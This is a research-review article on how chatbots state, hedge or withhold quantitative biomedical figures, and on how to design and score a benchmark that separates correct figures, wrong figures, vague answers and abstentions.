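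In everyday use, hedges seem to prompt few visible questions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. When users replied to a checkable claim, they questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. The ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to users who carried on was only 10% higher after an answer that expressed uncertainty than after other answers, but it was 83% higher after a refusal.

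In that study, Biswas and Lin could not see whether users opened a link or searched elsewhere, so people who saw a hedge may have checked the answer without telling the chatbot. They also could not assign hedges at random. In a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*), people opened the source for 70% of answers with a hedge and 30% of those without, but only six people took part.

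### Whether precise figures discourage checking

A figure such as "15.8%" looks measured, so a reader might check it less often than "about 16%". Studies of advice between people support part of this idea. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes an experiment in which players in a price-guessing game preferred advisers who suggested amounts like $63 to those who suggested $60. Schultze and Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, tested 195 people and found that they tended to follow more precise advice more closely, apparently because they thought it was better.

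The effect of precision may depend on who gives the number. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 112 people to guess what a shop had paid for a DVD drive. When the shop gave its selling price, people guessed $4.70 below a price of $29.75 but $8.20 below a price of $30, so their guesses stayed closer to the precise price. When a computer program gave the price, the gaps were $8.10 and $7.60, and precision made no clear difference. Chatbots are computer programs that write like people, so either result could apply to them.

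Ranges do not reliably make people more cautious either. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) say the evidence is mixed on whether people follow advice less when it comes with a range. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), gig drivers who saw an AI tool's earnings estimates as ranges did not trust the tool significantly less than drivers who saw single figures.

These studies measured trust or how far people followed a number, not how often they checked it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) adds that the research it reviews does not directly test whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use. Researchers could test whether vagueness affects checking of biomedical figures by showing people the same wrong prevalence written as "23.7%", "about 25%" or "20 to 30%", with a link to the true figure, and counting how many open the link.

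### The case for declining and the case for giving a number

One argument for having models decline when unsure is that a wrong figure looks just like a right one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a wrong AI answer without hedges got 33% of those questions right, compared with 65% for people who had no AI answers. The wrong answers replaced searches that would often have succeeded. People took 1.6 minutes per question without the AI and 2.1 minutes with it. Wrong figures can also spread, because someone who reads the background rate in the analyst's report may not know that it came from a chatbot. Zhu and colleagues add that another researcher who asks the chatbot may get a different rate and be unable to reproduce the analysis.

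This argument is weaker when the model is usually right. In Kim and colleagues' figures, plain AI answers raised accuracy by about 11 points when they were right and lowered it by about 32 when they were wrong. At those rates, people would do better with the AI than without it if fewer than about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Results from Avnat and colleagues and from Sadi and colleagues suggest that models are also poor at choosing when to decline or hedge.

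The opposing argument is that readers form an estimate even when the model doesn't give one. If the answer is only "rare", the reader has to guess the figure, usually with less information than the model has. In Hobor and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23%, whereas a patient who takes a 1-in-1,000 risk to be 10% is off by a factor of 100. Readers can also check a number against a source and correct it, which is hard to do with "fairly common".

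However, half of that model's estimates were off by more than 23%, and some other models did far worse. Errors are probably even larger for obscure diseases, where a reader is also least likely to recognise an implausible figure.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem. The first supports an answer such as "I don't know the rate, but the prescribing information gives it", and the second supports one such as "about 1 in 1,000, though I'm not certain". Neither supports answering only "relatively rare", which gives the reader no figure and no reason to look for one.

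### When each kind of answer costs less

Expertise matters partly because experts notice when an answer is too vague to use. A drug-safety analyst who reads "rare" knows that the calculation needs a rate, while a patient may not realise that anything is missing. Experts are also more likely to spot an absurd figure, but expertise is less help with a plausible error, such as 5 per 100,000 instead of 2.

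A chatbot has more reason to decline to give a figure when the reader has a source that contains the number and will open it. Chatbots often make sources harder to reach than they should be. Biswas and Lin found wording that appealed to research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of replies, but a web address in only 1.33%. The first figure is probably too high, since a small check found that about a third of the matches were false. The saved conversations may also have lost some links, which would make the second figure too low. If the reader has no usable source, an approximate figure with an honest range is usually more useful than a refusal.

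High stakes favour declining to give a figure only when declining is harmless. The analyst who gets a vague answer loses little more than the time to search, so v stays near zero, and raising λ from 2 to 20 raises the required chance of being right from 67% to 95%. For the patient, higher stakes also make misreading a vague word more harmful. If λ is 2 and v is −1, a figure needs a 33% chance of being right. Making both harms ten times as large raises that only to 48%.

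The chance that someone will notice an error can matter as much as its size. If the chatbot gives the analyst a background rate that is too low, the drug looks more dangerous than it is, so the company investigates and someone will probably look up the true rate. If the rate is too high, the drug looks safe and nobody has a reason to check the rate.

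## How to test models on quantitative biomedical facts

The test described here lets models answer in their own words and then counts correct figures, wrong figures, vague answers and abstentions separately, a combination none of the studies above used. One person could run it by hand with 50 questions, but comparing models takes several hundred questions and a simple program that sends them and saves the replies.

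### Writing the questions

Each question should specify the measure, the population, the place and the period. One example is "What percentage of US adults aged 18 and over had diabetes, diagnosed or undiagnosed, between 2017 and March 2020?" The CDC puts the figure at 14.7%.

Zhu and colleagues asked only about years before 2021 because ChatGPT's training data then ended in September 2021. A test of recall should likewise use only figures the model could have learned. A few questions about later figures are worth adding as a separate group, because a model without search must be guessing if it answers them with a precise value.

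Complete questions also make replies easier to judge. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied how doctors marked chatbot replies in OpenAI's HealthBench test. When a user's message was ambiguous or lacked context, the odds that doctors disagreed about a reply were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. When the medical evidence was uncertain, the odds hardly changed.

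The set should cover several kinds of quantity, because a model that knows the prevalence of diabetes may know nothing about a rare disease.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Common condition | The diabetes question above |
| Rare condition | "How many people per 100,000 in the United States had ALS in 2015?" |
| Side effect or diagnostic test | "In the main trial of this drug, what percentage of patients taking it had nausea within 12 weeks?" |
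| Laboratory biology | "How many minutes does *E. coli* take to divide in rich medium at 37°C?" |

Laboratory questions should name the organism or cell type and the conditions, rather than a population and place. *E. coli*, for example, divides about every 20 minutes in rich medium at 37°C but can take more than an hour in nutrient-poor medium.

### Recording the reference values

Judging a reply fairly takes more than a single number in an answer key. The record for the diabetes question might look like this:

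| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference value | 14.7% |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval of 13.2% to 16.4% |
| Source | CDC, *National Diabetes Statistics Report* |
| Period covered | 2017 to March 2020 |
| Other published values | Age-adjusted: 13.2% or 14.8%, depending on the analysis |
| Earlier value | The figure in the previous edition |
| Last checked | Date and initials |

A second person should check every entry. In Zhu and colleagues' study, one researcher searched for the benchmark figures and another verified them all.

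The uncertainty matters because it can be as large as the allowed margin. A 10% margin around 14.7% runs from 13.2% to 16.2%, almost the same as the confidence interval. For rare diseases, the interval can be much wider. If a registry found 20 cases in a year, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 12 to 31, so a 10% margin would be stricter than the data can support. A fair rule is to accept any figure within either the margin or the confidence interval.

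Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, took a similar approach with US survey data. They drew many random samples from each survey, each as large as the original, to see how much the results varied by chance. They intended to give full marks to any answer statistically indistinguishable from the survey's result.

### Asking each question in three ways

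The three versions contain the same question and differ only in the instruction that follows it.

| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| As a user would ask | None |
| Number required | "Answer with a single number." |
| "I don't know" allowed | "Answer with a single number, or say 'I don't know' if you are unsure." |

Comparing the first two versions helps to explain why a model gives vague answers. Suppose it answers 40 questions vaguely in the first version. If it gets 30 of them right in the second version, which requires a number, it could have given most of those 30 figures the first time. If it gets only 3 right, the vague wording mostly stood in for figures it could not recall. The third version shows how well the model chooses when to abstain.

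The wording of an instruction may also affect the results, so it is worth trying a second phrasing on a sample of questions. Avnat and colleagues tried eight prompts on 100 multiple-choice questions, changing the order of the answer options and whether "I do not know" was among them. No order did significantly better than the others, but free-text replies may vary more.

Every question needs a fresh session, with any memory feature switched off, so that earlier replies cannot influence later ones. Three sessions per version are enough to show whether a model's figures are stable. Testers who want to learn what users see should keep the product's default settings. Avnat and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0. This makes replies more repeatable than in an ordinary chat.

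Testers should then run the whole set again with web search on and keep those results separate from the first. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on biology research tasks with and without web search and a tool for running code. The tools helped a great deal with questions about the text of papers, patents and clinical trials. Models still struggled when the answer was in a figure, a supplementary file or a specialised database, where many biomedical quantities are found. Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access for 11 groups of questions on which it had scored 0, and it scored 0 on all of them again.

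With 400 questions, three versions, three sessions and two search settings, each model produces 7,200 replies. The tester should save each one in full, with the date, the settings and the exact name of the model, because companies replace models with little notice. Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) lost access to DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking partway through their work on *EPIQAL*. Its replacement got 70% right on one set of questions, compared with 82% for the original.

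### Sorting the replies

Every reply goes into one of six classes. The examples are for the diabetes question, with figures from 13.2% to 16.4% accepted.

| Class | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figure | One number, within the tolerance | "About 15%" |
| Wrong figure | One number, outside the tolerance | "About 11%" |
| Correct range | Contains the reference value | "13 to 17%" |
| Wrong range | Does not contain it | "8 to 12%" |
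| Vague answer | Describes the quantity in words only | "It's quite common" |
| Abstention | Does not answer | "I don't know" or "Do you mean type 2?" |

The tester should write down rules for less straightforward replies before marking begins. "Common, affecting about 15% of adults" counts as a figure because a reader can check the number. "One in seven" also counts as a figure, although it is in words. "More than 10%" counts as a range from 10% to 100%. If a reply gives several figures, the marker scores the one for the population in the question, or the first one if the reply does not label them.

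Hedges belong in a separate column, since "I think it's about 15%" is still correct if the true figure is 15%. The tester can then also check whether hedged figures are wrong more often than unhedged ones. Requests for clarification need an explicit scoring rule, because the raters in Sadi and colleagues' study at first marked many of them as wrong.

Another column can record the likely reason for a wrong figure, such as an old edition, a different definition or a conversion error. A developer would handle a mistake with a known cause differently from a figure with no apparent source.

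### Reporting the answer rate with the error rate

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a model that guesses from one that abstains. These results are for three invented models, each tested on 100 questions.

| Result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figures and ranges | 50 | 46 | 46 |
| Wrong figures and ranges | 45 | 9 | 9 |
| Vague answers | 3 | 5 | 40 |
| Abstentions | 2 | 40 | 5 |
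| Accuracy over all questions | 50% | 46% | 46% |
| Answer rate | 95% | 55% | 55% |
| Error rate among answers given | 47% | 16% | 16% |

Model A has the highest accuracy, but nearly half of its answers are wrong. It gives four more correct answers than Model B, but also 36 more wrong ones. The error rate can also be misleading, since a model that answered only the five easiest questions might have an error rate of zero.

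Models B and C have the same three percentages and differ only in their counts of vague answers and abstentions. With Model B, 40 users learn that the model has no figure, while with Model C, 40 users get something like "fairly common", which they may take for an answer. A report should therefore give all six counts for each version of the questions. Anyone who wants a single score also has to choose a penalty for wrong answers, which depends on what the figures are for.

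### Three ways to score a figure

A ±10% band sorts figures into right and wrong but does not show how wrong they are. Absolute error is the distance between the answer and the reference value, here in percentage points. The log ratio compares them by division:

log ratio = log₁₀(answer ÷ reference value)

It is 0 for an exact answer, 1 for an answer ten times too high and −1 for one ten times too low.

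| Reference value | Answer | Within ±10%? | Absolute error | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 15% | Yes | 0.3 points | 0.01 |
| 14.7% | 11% | No | 3.7 points | −0.13 |
| 0.01% | 0.012% | No | 0.002 points | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | No | 0.09 points | 1.00 |
| 90% | 99% | Yes | 9 points | 0.04 |

If a disease affects 0.01% of people, an answer of 0.1% is ten times too high and would lead a health service to expect 1,000 patients per million people instead of 100. Yet its absolute error is only 0.09 percentage points, which looks excellent. The band rejects this answer, but it also rejects 0.012%, which is close enough for most purposes. Only the log ratio gives a large error for 0.1% and a small one for 0.012%.

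Rounding can also put an answer outside the band. If a model rounds an incidence of 3.4 per million to 3 per million, its answer is 12% too low and fails, but an answer that rounds 14.7% to 15% passes.

The log ratio works badly for high percentages, as the last row shows. A test with 90% sensitivity misses 10 of every 100 patients with the disease, but at 99% it would miss only one. An answer of 99% still counts as a small error under both the band and the log ratio. Applying the log ratio to the share of patients the test misses corrects this, giving log₁₀(1 ÷ 10), or −1.

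A useful summary is the median absolute log ratio. A median of 0.3 means that half of the figures were off by a factor of two or more. The signed median shows whether a model tends to answer too high or too low. Zero has no logarithm, so the tester should count answers of 0% separately. Models that abstain on hard questions will have smaller errors on the rest, so a fair comparison of two models uses only the questions that both answered.

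Most readers find the band easiest to understand, and it also determines whether a figure counts as right or wrong in the six classes. The log ratio should accompany it whenever the set includes rare conditions. Absolute error suits quantities within a narrow range, such as the prevalences of several common diseases.

### Scoring a range

Counting how often ranges contain the true value rewards a model for saying "0 to 100%". The interval score, which Epstein and colleagues used in FermiEval, adds a cost for width. For a range from L to U, it is

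(U − L) + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the true value to the nearest end

The second part applies only if the true value lies outside the range. The allowed chance of a miss is α. For a 95% range, α is 0.05, so each unit of distance between the true value and the range adds 40 to the score. Lower scores are better. The table uses base-10 logarithms, like the log ratio, and a reference value of 14.7%.

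| 95% range | Width | Penalty for missing | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16% | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 10 to 20% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 to 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 11 to 13% | 0.07 | 2.14 | 2.21 |

The range of 11 to 13% misses the true value by less than two percentage points but scores slightly worse than 1 to 100%, which is almost useless. The penalty is harsh because the tester asked for 95% ranges, which should rarely miss. If the tester had asked for 90% ranges, each unit of distance would add 20 to the score, and 11 to 13% would score 1.14.

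The interval score therefore needs a stated confidence level. If a model offers "13 to 17%" unprompted, the tester can't tell whether that is a 50% or a 99% range. For such replies, the tester can report only how often the ranges contained the reference value and how wide they were. To use the interval score, the tester would add a fourth version of each question that asks for a 95% range.

### How many questions

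If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

In Zhu and colleagues' study, 32 of ChatGPT-4's 42 replies (76%) were correct. The margin of error is 13 percentage points, so its true accuracy on such questions could be from about 63% to 89%.

| Independent replies | Margin around 76% |
|---|---|
| 21 | ±18 points |
| 42 | ±13 points |
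| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Zhu and colleagues' 42 replies were not independent, because they came from 21 questions asked twice. If a model always did equally well on both occasions, the second round would add nothing and the margin would be 18 points. In general, the number of independent replies that a test is worth is

total replies ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of replies per question and r is the correlation between them. With 400 questions, three sessions and a correlation of 0.7, the 1,200 replies are worth 500 independent ones. That reduces the margin only from 4.2 points to 3.7. Repeated sessions are useful for measuring consistency, but more questions do more for precision.

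Smaller groups have wider margins of error. If the 400 questions split equally into the four groups above, each group has 100 questions and a margin of about 8 points. The margin for the error rate among answers given depends on how many answers the model gave. Model B gave 55, so its 16% error rate has a margin of 10 points.

To compare two models, testers should give both the same questions and look at those that only one model answered correctly. Suppose there are 45 such questions, 30 answered correctly by one model and 15 by the other. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 5% of the time.

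### Memorised questions and changing figures

This test measures recall of published figures, so a model can fairly learn the 14.7% from CDC's report, but not from a published copy of the test. Researchers call the second case contamination, and *From Small to Large* (2026) examines it in tests of medical reasoning.

A common safeguard against contamination is to write new questions from sources published after the model's training. Wei and colleagues did this with 96 articles, and the ranking of the models hardly changed, but their models were given each article. The safeguard does not work for unaided recall, because a model cannot recall a figure published after its training. Statistics for unpublished subgroups, such as those Renda and colleagues calculated, have a similar limit because they test estimation rather than recall. A better safeguard for tests of recall is to write new questions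 about old figures and keep half of the questions private. If a later model does much better on the public half, contamination is a likely cause.

Reference values also go out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) examines outdated medical knowledge in eight models, using 16,501 questions based on Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on treatments. The tester should recheck each reference value before a new round of testing. Stating the period in the question helps, since a revised estimate for 2024 does not make the estimate for 2017 to 2020 wrong. If the record also keeps earlier values, a marker can recognise an old figure in a model's answer.

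Sources for the same period can disagree. The biologists who wrote questions for LABBench2 had to make sure that no other source contradicted the answer. This rule makes the answers unambiguous, but it excludes many of the quantities on which models probably do worst. Test writers could instead accept any value between the lowest and highest credible estimates, drop a question only if those estimates differ by more than a factor of two, and report how many they dropped.

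### Graders that agree on the wrong rule

A program can reliably compare two numbers, but extracting them from a reply is harder. The grader has to recognise that "1 in 700" and "0.14%" are nearly the same, and that "1 in 100 or 10%" contradicts itself. Another language model can do this, but the tester should check a few hundred of its decisions by hand, with replies from all six classes. The tester should also measure agreement separately for each class, because if only 5% of replies are vague, a grader that labels every vague reply an abstention can still agree with a person 95% of the time.

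The choice of grader can also favour one of the models. In Bolton, Poyiadzi and colleagues' *RAmBLA* (2024), GPT-4 graded free-text answers from four models, including GPT-4 itself. Wei and colleagues used checkers from three companies but warn that models from different companies can still share blind spots.

Norman and colleagues give an example of a repeatable measure with an absurd result. They used automatic measures of hallucination to score a doctor's and GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions, and the doctor's came out considerably worse. On a measure that counted factual claims, the doctor's answers scored 14.93 and the model's scored 4.97. Another measure checked for references to evidence. The doctor gave none, and he said "med school" when the researchers asked what source he would cite.

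Human raters can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose raters must mark a range correct if it contains the reference value, and a model replies "between 0 and 100%". Two careful raters will both mark it correct, so their measured agreement will be perfect. Adding raters would not help, because the rule is at fault. One safeguard is to have an epidemiologist or clinician who did not write the rules read about 50 replies and identify which ones a reader could use. Any mismatch between the expert's judgments and the raters' marks is a reason to revise the rules before the main test.

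### What existing tests measure

No test in the table below counts vague answers separately, and only the first three are mainly about recalling quantities without a source.

| Test | What the model receives | Form of answer | Unaided numerical recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | A question | Free text | Yes |
| Avnat and colleagues | A question and ranges | A range or "I do not know" | Yes, but only approximate |
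| Plečko and colleagues | A question and answer options | An option | Yes, but only approximate |
| EpiQAL | A question, an article and options | One or more options | No |
| RAmBLA | Usually a question and an abstract | A keyword or free text | No |
| HealthBench | A health conversation | Free text | Only incidentally |
| LABBench2 | A biology research task | Mostly free text | Partly, when run without tools |

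Plečko and colleagues' test is the broadest of the first three, with 169 tasks from ten US datasets on health, work, crime and other subjects. In one version, a model chooses from 22 options: 0%, 100% and twenty bands of five percentage points. The score compares the model's error with that of a simple guess, such as 50% for everyone. On the easier tasks, the best openly available model scored 41 out of 100. The models tested on a set of harder tasks included GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. None did appreciably better than 46, which is what giving every subgroup the overall average would have scored.

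The answer bands make the test unsuitable for rare diseases. If a disease affects 0.01% of people, the correct option is "0%–5%". The scoring treats that choice as 2.5%, which is 250 times the true figure.

EpiQAL is about epidemiology, but its questions test reading and reasoning. The main set comes from 500 articles on neglected tropical diseases. One question asks which outcome measure the World Health Organization recommends for judging drugs against intestinal worms. The models still got some questions right when Wei and colleagues withheld the articles, but that experiment does not isolate recall of figures. Wrong options that used the wrong measure misled the models 9.4% of the time, even with the article available, which is relevant to questions about prevalence and incidence because the two are easy to confuse.

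RAmBLA tests abstention directly by giving the model a question with only irrelevant text, to which it should reply "Unknown". GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did so every time, and a small Llama 2 model did so 62% of the time. The larger models could therefore follow an instruction to rely on the text, but the test does not measure whether they would abstain when their own recall of a prevalence was poor.

HealthBench comes closest to ordinary use. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 conversations, and 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to develop it. A grader checks each reply against a list of criteria and adds up the points. In an example from *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), a reply that earns 5 of 10 possible points scores 0.5. In a conversation from HealthBench's hedging theme, a user demands the cause of a headache but refuses to give any details, and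 the medical assistant under test declines to diagnose it.

That theme concerns whether a reply expresses suitable doubt, which it could do without giving a figure. An answer of "relatively rare" would lose points only if a criterion asked for a number. Borgohain and Mariathas classified about 70% of the criteria they studied as normative, meaning that these criteria concern what a good reply should do rather than whether a fact is right. According to *GAPS* (2025), the criteria also have no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. Doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the judgements, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. That level of agreement may be acceptable for judging tone or completeness, but a test of figures can be much stricter.

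LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks, including 120 questions about clinical trials and 100 that require a model to find a particular table. Without tools, a model has to answer these from what it has learned, so the numerical ones could serve as a hard test of recall. But Laurent and colleagues designed them to test retrieval, and they report overall accuracy for each type of task.

Newer life-science tests focus less on recall. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a shift towards tasks that resemble scientists' daily work. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, presents 750 such tasks and criticises earlier tests for asking narrow questions that need only knowledge. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) likewise argues that research rarely resembles "a single fact-recall question". For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar and Singhal (2026) built 149 tasks from changes scientists had made to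 published laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

This shift makes sense for judging research assistants, but it leaves little recent evidence on the simpler question of how often a model gets a published figure right. Medical tests that contain many numbers do not provide that evidence. Nguyen and colleagues found numerical information in at least 73.5% of the questions in each medical dataset they examined, but a question can mention a blood pressure of 120/80 and still ask for the name of a drug.

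Adapting Avnat and colleagues' questions may be the quickest way to build the test described here. Their database already holds a minimum, maximum and middle value for each quantity, so a tester could remove the answer options, ask for a figure and score it against those values. Most of the questions are about sensitivity and fewer than 900 are about prevalence, so the tester would still have to write most of the questions about how common diseases are.
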